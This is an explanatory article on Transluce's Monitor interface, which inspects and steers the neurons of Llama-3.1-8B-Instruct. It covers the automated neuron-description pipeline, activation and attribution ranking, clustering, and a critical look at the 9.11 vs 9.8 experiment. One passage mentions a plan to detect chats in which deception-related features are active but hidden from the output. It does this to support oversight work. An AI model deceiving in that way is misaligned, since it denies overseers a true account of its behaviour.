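# Transluce Monitor: a 2024 interface for inspecting the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

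## Before the release: what a neuron is and how Transluce described every one of them

Monitor is a web tool for looking inside a language model while it answers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released it in October 2024 for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. During a chat, Monitor lists the model's most active internal units, shows a short English description of each, and lets the user strengthen or weaken them. It became known mainly for one demonstration, which linked the model's wrong answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 to units whose descriptions mention Bible verses, dates and the September 11 attacks.

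The tool depends on those phrases. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, far too many for people to describe by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had language models write the descriptions instead, using a method adapted from one that OpenAI had published the year before.

### What a neuron computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. Researchers call the running list at each position the residual stream, since every layer adds its result to it. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) summarizes each layer as an attention part, which weights the input tokens and uses those weights to update the stream, followed by an MLP (multilayer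 perceptron), which computes activations from the updated stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

A neuron is one unit of an MLP. Each of the model's 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752. At every token, a neuron has a single value, called its activation. The MLP multiplies the activation by the neuron's fixed output weights and adds the result to the residual stream.

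In older transformers a neuron typically computed one weighted sum of the stream and passed it through a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Llama's MLPs are gated, a design that Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and a gated neuron computes two weighted sums. Choi and colleagues write the activation of neuron *i* on a text *d* as

φᵢ(d) = SiLU(wᵢ¹ · z) × (wᵢ² · z)

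where z is the residual stream as it enters the MLP and wᵢ¹ and wᵢ² are two learned lists of weights. SiLU(x) is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For large positive x it is almost x itself, for large negative x it is almost zero, and it never falls below about −0.28. Suppose the first sum is 3, so that its SiLU is about 2.86. If the second sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7; if the second sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the first sum is −3, its SiLU is only −0.14, and the activation stays small unless the second sum is very large. The first sum therefore works roughly as a gate, and when the gate is open the second sum sets the sign.

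The sign matters because a neuron's output weights are fixed, so an activation of −5.7 pushes the residual stream in exactly the opposite direction from an activation of 5.7. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the positive and negative sides of each neuron, its two polarities, separately. Sometimes the two are related. For example, one of their neurons is most positive on text about the eastern Sierra or breweries on the East Coast, and most negative on text about Portland, Puget Sound and homes for sale in Washington State. Later work on the same model, such as *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), also describes each polarity separately.

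Many neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and a short phrase describes at best part of their behaviour. For neuron 7122 in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, *NeuronScope* (2026), a method built for such neurons, gives one description about carrying out actions in a precisely specified order and another about the word "succession". Transluce's approach gives the same neuron a description that starts with the verbs "is" and "be" and the pronoun "it". One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread several concepts over the same neurons.

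By 2024, many researchers had therefore turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts those activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that neuron activations usually have no simple interpretation and that SAE features may be easier to interpret. Choi and colleagues kept to neurons because they found the descriptions useful enough for understanding a model, and because neurons come with the model, whereas training an SAE takes a lot of computation. Their pipeline would also accept SAE features as input.

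### OpenAI's method of 2023

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. According to Lee and colleagues, Bills's team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and asked for a short explanation.

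The scoring was more original. A second instance of GPT-4, the simulator, received the explanation without the real activations and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the neuron would be at each token in a set of scoring excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when the predictions are no better than noise.

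The average score was 0.151. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but conceded that most of these were "not very interesting" and that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores also dropped steeply as the explained model grew. This trend was discouraging for describing the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about five times the size of GPT-2 XL.

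A high score also did not guarantee that an explanation was accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 of the explanations that had scored 0.8 or more and tested them on new sentences. They found that 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. Scoring could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. For example, suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but ten excerpts will very rarely include "2001", so the error usually doesn't lower the score.

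### Transluce's pipeline

Choi and colleagues kept the outline of this method but changed most of its parts. They first collected exemplars, the text excerpts on which a neuron takes its most extreme values. Because the model learned from web text before it became a chat model, they searched all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and ten billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned crawl of the web. Each excerpt is at most 95 tokens long, and the first 30 are the standard opening of a Llama chat. The team added this opening to the web excerpts too, so that the model processed them as though a user had typed them. They divided the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for testing. For every neuron, they kept one set of exemplars with the most positive activations and another with the most negative.

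Choi and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI language model, as the explainer, which turned exemplars into candidate descriptions. Its prompt contained 10 to 20 exemplars and one solved example drawn from 19 artificial "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI had written with known answers. OpenAI's layout listed tokens with numbers, which breaks up the text, so the team instead put double braces around the strongly activating tokens. They took the idea from Lee and colleagues, who had used square brackets and cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. Lee and colleagues had found that the new layout improved explanations written by GPT-3.5 but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Choi and colleagues found that OpenAI's layout gave lower scores with GPT-4o-mini.

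The largest gains came from having the explainer generate many candidate descriptions for each polarity, using a somewhat different prompt each time, and keeping the best one. Adding more solved examples to the prompt lowered the scores, as did telling the explainer to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidates too similar to one another.

The positive side of neuron 8883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883) shows what this selection does. Layer numbers start at zero, so this is the model's last layer. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, a bug report with the status "NOTABUG" and an Italian sentence about black holes. GPT-4o-mini produced these five candidates, here in shortened form:

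| Candidate description of L31/N8883 (positive side) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

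The exemplars share the letters "ab", as in "NOTABUG" and the Italian *stabilito*, or their Cyrillic counterpart, as in the Russian word for a set. Only one of the five candidate descriptions mentioned this. A reader who skims the exemplars might well settle on official documents, which is the worst of the five. If the team had generated only one description, they would probably have stored a useless one.

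Transluce used a simulator to score each candidate description on 25 excerpts from the part of the data reserved for choosing among candidates: the 20 with the strongest activations and 5 random ones. The random excerpts penalise broad descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none. As in OpenAI's method, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, computed over all tokens of all the excerpts together.

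OpenAI's kind of simulator, a large model with a long prompt, was too slow and expensive to run on dozens of candidates for every neuron. The team therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and an excerpt and output a number from 0 to 10 at each token. A simulator should be trained on accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to identify those cheaply, so they worked in two rounds. They trained the first simulator on randomly picked candidates for about 2,100 neurons, each paired with the neuron's real activations. They then used it to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained a second simulator on the best-ranked descriptions. The second simulator did the scoring from then on.

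The last step was distillation, which means training a model on the best outputs of another. For 2,000 random neurons, the team had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions per polarity, kept the best one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce that description directly from the exemplars. The fine-tuned model needed 50 candidates to reach a score that would have taken the original model about 150. The average score of the best candidate followed a power law in the number of candidates, rising steeply at first and slowly later, and the team settled on 25. For each polarity of each of the 458,752 neurons, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates, and the one with the highest simulation score went into the database that Monitor uses.

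The team then repeated the distillation with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model the same size as the subject, as the explainer. This explainer scored slightly higher still, but the database contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions because the team could obtain them faster. Transluce published the weights of the Llama explainer and the simulator on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### How good the descriptions are

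The study also compared the automated descriptions with human ones. Four experts first described a few neurons, and the one whose descriptions scored best, a co-author of the study, then described 100 random neurons, one polarity each. This annotator saw the same pool of exemplars as the explainer and could run the simulator and revise, doing so about three times per neuron. On the excerpts reserved for testing, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. For a neuron that responds to vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, the two descriptions had nearly the same content and scored 0.83 and 0.74.

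The simulator used in that comparison was not neutral, because it had been trained on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted as OpenAI had and did not fine-tune. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated description scored higher for 65 neurons. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the evidence for it was much weaker than before. The pipeline also had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the annotator had three. It therefore seems to match a careful human on this measure, rather than exceed one. That is still valuable, because the annotator needed 3.6 minutes per description, and describing both sides of every neuron at that speed would take about 55,000 hours.

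The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 doesn't show that descriptions became four times better in a year and a half, because the two scores were measured differently. Choi and colleagues warn that the explained model and the source of the excerpts differ. The simulator also differs, and the 70B result shows how much that alone can matter. The scoring excerpts differ too, with 20 strong and 5 random instead of OpenAI's five of each.

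Part of a simulation score can come from telling strong excerpts from random ones, without any skill at picking out the right tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows this using OpenAI's data for 400 neurons, on which GPT-4's simulations average 0.160. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the five top excerpts, which the files list first, scored 0.227. GPT-4 could not see that order, so the result does not show that the simulator cheated. Chen did not test Transluce's sets, which also mix strong and random excerpts. The comparison with the human annotator is less affected, because both sets of descriptions were scored on the same excerpts, but the absolute level of 0.61 is harder to interpret.

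Quality also varies across layers, with the average score falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores form two separate peaks, so few neurons there score near their layer's average.

### What it cost

Choi and colleagues put the cost at about $0.046 per neuron. OpenAI charged $15,951 for the explainer, which processed 50.8 billion tokens and generated 595 million. The simulator ran for 2,891 GPU hours, which cost $5,174. The total for all 458,752 neurons was $21,125, or 2.3 cents per description. Nearly all the tokens were used to read exemplars. Each of the roughly 23 million candidate descriptions required about 2,200 prompt tokens and was about 26 tokens long.

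The sum doesn't include the search for exemplars, the training of the explainer and the simulator, or the researchers' time. The search takes around 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, according to *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the notes that accompany Transluce's code. At the price per GPU hour that the team paid for simulation, this adds a few hundred dollars at most.

### Limits the authors name

Both the explainer and the simulator worked mostly with the excerpts on which a neuron is most active, so a description may not hold when the neuron is moderately active. This is a practical problem for Monitor because, as Choi and colleagues observed, neurons with a strong influence on a particular output often have activations outside the top range. The description it shows for such a neuron may therefore be based on texts quite unlike the chat in progress.

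During fine-tuning, the simulator may also have picked up links between wording and activations that no human reader would see. It would then give high scores to descriptions that predict activations well but tell people little. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar worry about OpenAI's method, and note that Bills and colleagues checked it by confirming that people prefer higher-scoring explanations. Choi and colleagues offer weaker evidence, which is that the human annotator and the machine tended to score well on the same neurons. They say this does not guarantee that the simulator agrees with human judgement. Selecting the best of 25 candidates on one set of excerpts could also inflate the scores, but the effect is small, an average drop of 0.04 on fresh excerpts for 100 neurons.

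Finally, a description covers what activates a neuron but not how the model uses that activation. In 2023 OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which the model might use to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. The same description would fit both. Huang and colleagues altered the activations of well-explained GPT-2 neurons to test whether the model's output changed as the explanations implied, and found little or no causal effect. Choi and colleagues think their descriptions could contribute to a causal account of the model's behaviour, but they do not provide one.

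## October 2024: how the interface works

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce, which launched on 23 October 2024. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from an AI conference in Singapore, lists him as an associate professor at Berkeley and the lab's chief executive, and MIT News describes Schwettmann as a research scientist. In its launch letter, Transluce announced Monitor, the neuron descriptions, and an agent that searches for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in a model. On 31 October, Transluce (2024) released the code for Monitor and the description pipeline in a public repository under the permissive MIT licence.

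Kevin Meng and colleagues presented the tool in *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (2024). They called the write-up a "technical demonstration", meaning that they had tested its claims less thoroughly than those in their research reports.

The launch letter says that tools of this kind should be open, so that outsiders can check them, and should scale, which for Transluce means that AI does most of the reading. Monitor follows the second requirement closely. Language models wrote the neuron descriptions in advance, and during a chat they also group the active neurons and name the groups, so most of what the user reads is text that one language model has written about another. The user decides which groups look out of place and whether to intervene.

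### From a message to a list of neurons

A user types a question, such as "Who is Nicholas Carlini?" (one of the team's examples), and Llama answers as it would in any chat. Each neuron has one activation at every token, so a 300-token chat produces nearly 138 million activations. Monitor can rank the neurons by activation or by attribution.

Raw activations are hard to compare because neurons have different ranges. In activation mode, Monitor therefore divides each activation by an extreme quantile of that neuron's usual range. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and an extreme quantile of 8, its score is 0.25. If another has an activation of 0.6 and an extreme quantile of 0.5, its score is 1.2, so it ranks higher despite its smaller raw activation.

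Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) worked out the details from the released code while using Monitor to study moral questions in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. The quantile for positive activations is the level that the neuron exceeds at only one token in 100,000, and the quantile for negative activations is the level it falls below equally rarely. The tool considers every token in the chat, including the standard opening and the model's answer. It keeps an activation only if the activation lies beyond one of these levels and the pipeline has flagged the neuron's description as interesting. Each remaining neuron then gets one row, for its highest score.

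After these filters, the lists for the 54 prompts that Dasdan and colleagues tried still had between 35,416 and 80,809 rows, or 8% to 18% of all the neurons in the model.

The default list covers the whole chat, so a neuron can rank high for a word in the user's question or for a word in the model's answer. Selecting particular tokens in the interface avoids this confusion, but the lists that Dasdan and colleagues exported did not record which token a score came from. Of the exported rows, 38.3% had negative scores, which arise when an activation and the quantile it is divided by have opposite signs. The choice of quantile also determines which description appears, so such a row seems to pair the neuron with the description of its opposite polarity. Sorting by score puts these rows at the bottom.

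### Attribution

A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. In attribution mode, the user picks one token of the answer, and Monitor estimates how much each neuron raised or lowered that token's log-probability. If *e* is the neuron's activation and *z* is the log-probability of the chosen token, the score is

attribution = e × dz/de

The second factor is a slope, the rate at which *z* changes as *e* changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this slope for every neuron in a single backward pass through the model. The direct alternative would be to set each neuron to zero in turn and rerun the model each time.

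Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3, so its attribution is 0.6. If the slope stayed the same as the activation fell to zero, switching the neuron off would lower the token's log-probability by 0.6. This would multiply the token's probability by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, so a token with a probability of 40% would fall to 22%. A negative attribution means that the neuron was lowering the token's probability.

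The slope usually changes, however, so attribution is only a linear estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of saturation, in which a curve rises steeply and then levels off. At an input of 1, the slope of its example curve is only 0.034, so multiplying input by slope suggests that the input hardly matters, but removing the input changes the output by 0.993.

A language model's output saturates in a similar way when one token is almost certain, so neurons with low attributions can have a large joint effect. Suppose a token has a probability of 99%, and three neurons each add 2 to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A small increase in the logit raises the log-probability by only one hundredth as much, so each neuron gets an attribution of 0.02. Based on these scores, removing all three neurons' contributions would lower the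 token's probability to about 93%. If the other tokens' logits stayed the same, it would fall to about 20%.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error of a closely related method, which estimates what would happen if a component took the value it has on a different input. The paper found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change. On three tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most influential components was 20% to 53% of the range of true effects. Those components were attention heads, though, and Monitor scores neurons. For neurons measured after their activation function, as in Monitor, adding a second-order term to the estimate reduced the error by only 2% to 7%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to the nearly linear effect of such neurons. Monitor's score is therefore a reasonable way to choose neurons for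 a closer look, but confirming an effect requires changing the neurons and running the model.

Transluce later refined the calculation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) still multiply activation by slope, but compute the slope on a simplified version of the model that holds the attention weights and parts of other nonlinear steps at their current values. They found this nearly always identified influential components better than integrated gradients, an established method that averages the slope over several points between a baseline and the actual activation.

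### The AI linter

A list of 50,000 neurons is too long for a person to read, so Monitor has an AI linter that groups active neurons by meaning. This lets users spot topics that have no obvious place in the conversation. The linter is named after programs that flag suspicious lines in source code.

The linter first uses GPT-4o-mini to shorten each neuron's description. An OpenAI embedding model then converts each shortened description into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Hierarchical clustering starts with each description in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average cosine distance between their members, which is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 1 for lists at right angles. Merging stops when no two clusters are within 0.6 of each other. Finally, GPT-4o-mini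 writes a short title for each cluster and rates how similar the descriptions in it are, from 1 (most similar) to 7.

A threshold of 0.6 is fairly loose, since two clusters can merge when the average cosine similarity between their members is only 0.4. The similarity rating helps users tell a coherent group from a mixed one, which may be hard to do from the title alone.

In the exports that Dasdan and colleagues collected, each prompt had between 286 and 755 clusters, listed from largest to smallest. The clusters for a prompt had between 2,189 and 7,130 members in total, far fewer than the rows in the neuron lists, so most listed neurons did not appear in any displayed cluster. The researchers could not determine which ones the tool had left out. A cluster comes first because it has many neurons with similar descriptions, but those neurons may not be especially active or have much influence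 on the answer.

Cluster titles only summarise the neuron descriptions, so they are a further step away from the model's computation. A simulator had at least tested each description against real activations, but there is no such test for the titles.

The user still has to decide whether an unexpected cluster points to a problem. In the moral questions, for instance, a cluster about restraint appeared with the words "tied up", and one about mathematics appeared with the word "rank". These could be stray associations that distort the answer, harmless traces of the prompt's wording, or part of how the model handles the question. Choi and colleagues also report that the linter sometimes failed to show informative clusters, and suggest that user feedback could guide it towards the concepts users want to explore.

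### Steering

To steer the model, the user types a phrase such as "cybersecurity" and chooses whether to weaken or strengthen the concept. The tool then retrieves the neurons whose descriptions best match the phrase, by default 500 to switch off or 50 to strengthen. Switching off more neurons makes sense because a concept may persist if many of the neurons that carry it remain active.

While the model generates a new answer, Monitor clamps these neurons at the tokens the user has chosen, which means it holds each neuron at a fixed value whatever the model would otherwise have computed. That value is a multiple of an extreme value for the neuron. The default multiple is 0 for switching a neuron off and 0.5 for strengthening it, so if a neuron's extreme value is 4, strengthening holds it at 2. The rest of the model runs as usual, so later layers respond to the altered activations.

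Clamping differs from the steering that Arora and colleagues used later, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a chosen factor. Multiplication has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero, whereas a clamp can introduce a concept that was absent from the conversation. But holding 50 neurons at half their extreme values can put the model in a state that ordinary text would rarely produce. Arora and colleagues point out that setting neurons to zero carries a similar risk, because zero may be an unusual value in that context. A strange answer after steering may therefore result from general disruption rather than the chosen concept.

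Steering also depends heavily on the quality of the descriptions, because the search compares the user's phrase only with them. Switching off a neuron that responds to both computer security and an unrelated topic removes its contribution to both. The search will probably miss that neuron if its description mentions only the unrelated topic. Choi and colleagues concluded from early experiments with the interface that steering needs descriptions that also predict where a neuron stays inactive, especially in closely related contexts. Their scoring method did little to test this, because it compared excerpts that strongly activated a neuron mainly with random ones.

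For this reason, a changed answer shows that the clamped neurons together affect the output, but not that the concept in the user's phrase was responsible. One way to test that would be to clamp the same number of unrelated neurons and compare the results.

### Two smaller demonstrations

Besides the comparison of 9.11 with 9.8, Meng and colleagues gave two smaller examples. In one, they asked Llama to identify Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher known for work on attacks against machine-learning systems. Llama replied that it did not know who he was, but Monitor showed active neurons described as related to cybersecurity. This suggests that the model had some information about Carlini that it left out of its answer.

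Meng and colleagues concede that a user can also get this information by asking the model to guess. Monitor was therefore not needed to retrieve it, although it could alert a user that there was something to ask about. The usefulness of such an alert depends on how often it would be wrong. Meng and colleagues did not measure this on a test set of names, so the example does not show how often cybersecurity neurons are also active for people the model knows nothing about.

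The example is a harmless case of something Transluce hoped to do on a larger scale. In its launch letter, Transluce describes plans to combine Monitor with the agent that searches for behaviours, so that users could look for chats in which features related to deception are active but do not show in the output. False alarms would matter much more in such a search, because the user might have no simple way to check whether the model was being deceptive.

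The other example shows why it is useful to steer at chosen tokens. In a story about two characters, Alice and Bob, the team strengthened neurons related to fish and birds, but only where one of the names appeared. Strengthening them throughout the text would probably push the whole story towards animals. A change at one name can affect a single character, because the model's attention layers carry information from that name to later parts of the text. Users can therefore explore what the model associates with one person in a conversation, separately from the general topic. Again, the team had no test set, so it is unclear how often such a change would spread to the other character.

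## The demonstration: why the model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8

Meng and colleagues asked Llama whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger, got the wrong answer, and used Monitor to look for a cause. This is the only one of the three examples that they followed up with a test on many questions.

### A well-known error

The mistake was already well known before the demonstration. In July 2024, in the Chinese television contest *Singer 2024*, Sun Nan received 13.8% of the online votes and Chanté Moore 13.11%, and some viewers claimed that Moore had the larger share. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), people asked chatbots which number was larger and got mixed results. The puzzle spread further when AI researchers Bill Yuchen Lin and Riley Goodside posted about it on X. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of the time,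 both chose 9.11.

The chatbots' answers were inconsistent. The Star reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao got the comparison right by treating the numbers as dollar amounts, but TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists Doubao among the models that failed. TechNode also reports that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi corrected their answers once users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests that the models could compare decimals but had interpreted the numbers as something else. The evidence is weak, though, because asking again also hints that the first answer was wrong.

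The wrong answer alone can't show why a model says 9.11 is larger than 9.8, because several different mistakes lead to it. A common guess was that the models were treating the numbers as software versions. Developers count 9.8, 9.9, 9.10, 9.11, so version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8, and models see many version numbers in training. Pupils make a similar mistake, presumably for reasons unrelated to software. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers*, a guide for teachers, describes pupils who treat the digits after the point as a second whole number and therefore expect 4.10 to come after 4.9. About 30% of Year 5 pupils in the university's Australian data think this way. A model might do something equally simple. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to a comparison of the final tokens, 11 and 9.

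### The session

Meng and colleagues began in activation mode, which ranks neurons by how active they are. The linter showed clusters about the September 11 attacks and about gravity. Americans call the attacks 9/11, and a falling object near the Earth's surface accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared. The clusters showed that Llama associated each number with something well known, but not that either association affected the answer, and nothing about gravity suggests that 9.11 is larger.

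The team then switched to attribution mode, which ranks neurons by their estimated effect on a chosen token in the answer. A cluster about Bible verses now also appeared. Few people would have thought to look for this, so it shows how the linter can provide unexpected leads.

However, attribution does not show how a neuron affects the answer. If a user selects the "11" in Llama's answer, the list will include any neuron that makes the model more likely to write "11" there. Some of these neurons might influence the comparison itself, while others might favour "11" after "9." in any text. The neurons' descriptions may also fit poorly here, because Choi and colleagues based them on each neuron's strongest activations, and the Bible-verse neurons had not stood out in activation mode.

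Finally, the team steered the model by entering the phrase "bible verses" and switching off the matching neurons, then doing the same with "terrorist attacks". With both sets off, Llama answered that 9.8 is bigger.

This corrected answer proves little by itself. The question has only two plausible answers, and the two steps would have switched off up to 1,000 neurons at Monitor's default of 500 per phrase. If Llama was already close to choosing 9.8, many unrelated changes might have had the same effect.

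### Dates, chapters and verses

Meng and colleagues proposed that Llama was reading the numbers as dates or Bible references. As dates, 9.8 and 9.11 are September 8 and September 11, or 9 August and 9 November where people write the day first. As Bible references, they are verses 8 and 11 of chapter 9. In each case 9.11 comes later, so the model will choose it if it treats "bigger" as "later".

On this hypothesis, Llama can compare decimals, but the neurons for dates and verses bias it towards a different order. Switching them off should make it read the numbers as decimals. The guess about software versions follows the same logic, because in dates, verses and versions, the part after the point is read as a whole number that can go past 9. Monitor suggested which of these readings was active in the model and provided a way to remove it.

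The team also found that about 0.4% of the neuron descriptions mention biblical terms. With two descriptions for each of the 458,752 neurons, that is roughly 3,700 descriptions. Given that many, it is less surprising than it first seems that a question about numbers involves some of these neurons, and a biblical cluster could fairly easily turn up by coincidence. The hypothesis therefore needed a test of whether the neurons affect the model's answer.

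### The follow-up experiment

Meng and colleagues wrote questions that compare X.Y with X.Z, where X runs from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. This gives 320 pairs, including 9.8 and 9.11, and the singing contest's 13.8 and 13.11. They put each pair into two question templates in both orders, for a total of 1,280 questions. Using both orders prevents a preference for the first or second number from raising the score, because a model that always chose the first number would get exactly half the questions right.

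They then measured accuracy with different groups of neurons set to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| Clusters found by the linter | 55% to 76%, depending on the cluster |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Bible verses, dates and phones combined | 79% in the results table, 77% in the text |

Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy from 55% to 76%, which is about 270 more correct answers and almost half as many errors. Switching off random sets of neurons changed accuracy by no more than two points, so the gain isn't a general effect of switching off 500 neurons. These results are much better evidence than the single corrected answer in the session.

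Switching off the neurons for both dates and Bible verses improved accuracy by only one to three points over switching off the verse neurons alone. The range reflects two figures in the write-up for the combined set, which differ by about 26 questions. If the date neurons were a separate and equally strong cause of the error, switching them off as well should have helped more. Perhaps many of the same neurons respond to both dates and verses, or dates matter less than the hypothesis suggests. Llama still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong with both sets off, so these neurons do not explain the whole error.

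The range of X could help separate dates from verses. A number such as 15.13 could refer to chapter 15, verse 13, but it cannot be a date, because neither 15 nor 13 can be a month. The same is true of the longer number in 128 of the 1,280 questions, those where X is above 12 and Z is 13. If reading the numbers as dates were an important cause of the error, Llama should do better on these questions than on the others.

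Meng and colleagues left the September 11 neurons out of the experiment because they were active only for 9.11. That number appears in only 16 of the questions, so switching off these neurons could hardly have changed the overall accuracy. The experiment therefore supports only one of the two steps in the session. The only evidence that neurons about the attacks contributed to the error is the one conversation in which the team switched them off after the Bible-verse neurons.

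The starting accuracy of 55% is also hard to interpret. A model that always read the numbers as dates or verses would score 0%, and one that always read them as decimals would score 100%. Llama's score might reflect uncertainty on most questions, or it might be an average of very different results. The second possibility is serious because wording has a strong effect. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same model got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong at least 95% of the time in two prompt formats and never in a third. If the two templates differed that much, most of the gain could have come from one of them. The README for Transluce's released code covers Monitor and the neuron descriptions but does not mention this experiment or give the templates.

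### The team's own doubts

Meng and colleagues did not regard their explanation as established. They also suggested that too many active concepts might distract the model. In that case, switching off the Bible-verse neurons helps because it leaves fewer concepts active, whether or not Llama interpreted the numbers as verses.

Switching off random neurons is a weak test of this alternative, since most of them probably had little to do with the question. If Monitor's filters let through 8% to 18% of neurons, as they did for Dasdan and colleagues, a random set of 500 would include only 40 to 90 that Monitor would list. A better comparison would be to switch off 500 neurons that are as active as the Bible-verse neurons but concern other topics.

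The team came close to that comparison when it observed that neurons related to climbing were also active but did not matter for the answer. This counts against the simplest version of the distraction account, in which removing any active concept should help. It also fits poorly with the team's preferred explanation. Climbing may have come up because American rock climbers grade routes 5.8, 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, with higher numbers for harder routes. If so, the climbing neurons should have pushed Llama toward the wrong answer, since 5.11 ranks above 5.8 in that system, yet they had no noticeable influence. A plausible explanation of how a concept could cause the error is therefore not enough to show that it does.

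The neurons may also be polysemantic. A neuron whose description mentions Bible verses might also respond to numbered clauses in a contract, or to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. Verse references could be its strongest trigger without being its main role in the model. Such neurons would still contribute to the error, so switching them off would still improve accuracy, but "Bible verses" would be a misleading name for them. Measuring their activations on numbers in contracts, manuals and price lists, where a biblical reading makes no sense, could help test this.

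Lastly, the team tested the concepts on the same examples it used to find them. Choosing the best of several clusters and reporting its accuracy on those examples makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Chance could account for only a small part of the gain, because a score on 1,280 questions typically varies by one or two points. It is less certain that the result would hold for other numbers. To check, the team could have searched for concepts using values of X from 1 to 10, for instance, and measured accuracy on values from 11 to 20.

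### A test set in which the shorter number always wins

The ranges Meng and colleagues chose create a further problem, which is not among the doubts they list. Y is always between 6 and 9 and Z between 10 and 13, so the decimal part is at least .6 in the number with one decimal digit and at most .13 in the number with two. The number with one decimal digit is therefore larger in all 320 pairs.

A model could therefore answer all 1,280 questions correctly by always choosing the shorter number, without comparing their values. The University of Melbourne estimates that about 10% of pupils in Years 5 to 10 tend to pick the shorter decimal as the larger. Some of them reason that tenths are bigger than hundredths, and conclude that 0.4 is greater than 0.83.

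The rise to 76% therefore has two possible explanations. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons may have removed a misleading interpretation, so that Llama compared the numbers as decimals. Or it may have made Llama less likely to write a two-digit number after the point, whatever the question. The second explanation is plausible because neurons that respond to verse numbers could well help the model write them, and the team found the cluster through attribution, which identifies neurons that favour a particular token. Switching off random neurons can't rule out this explanation, since few of them would have any connection with numbers of this form.

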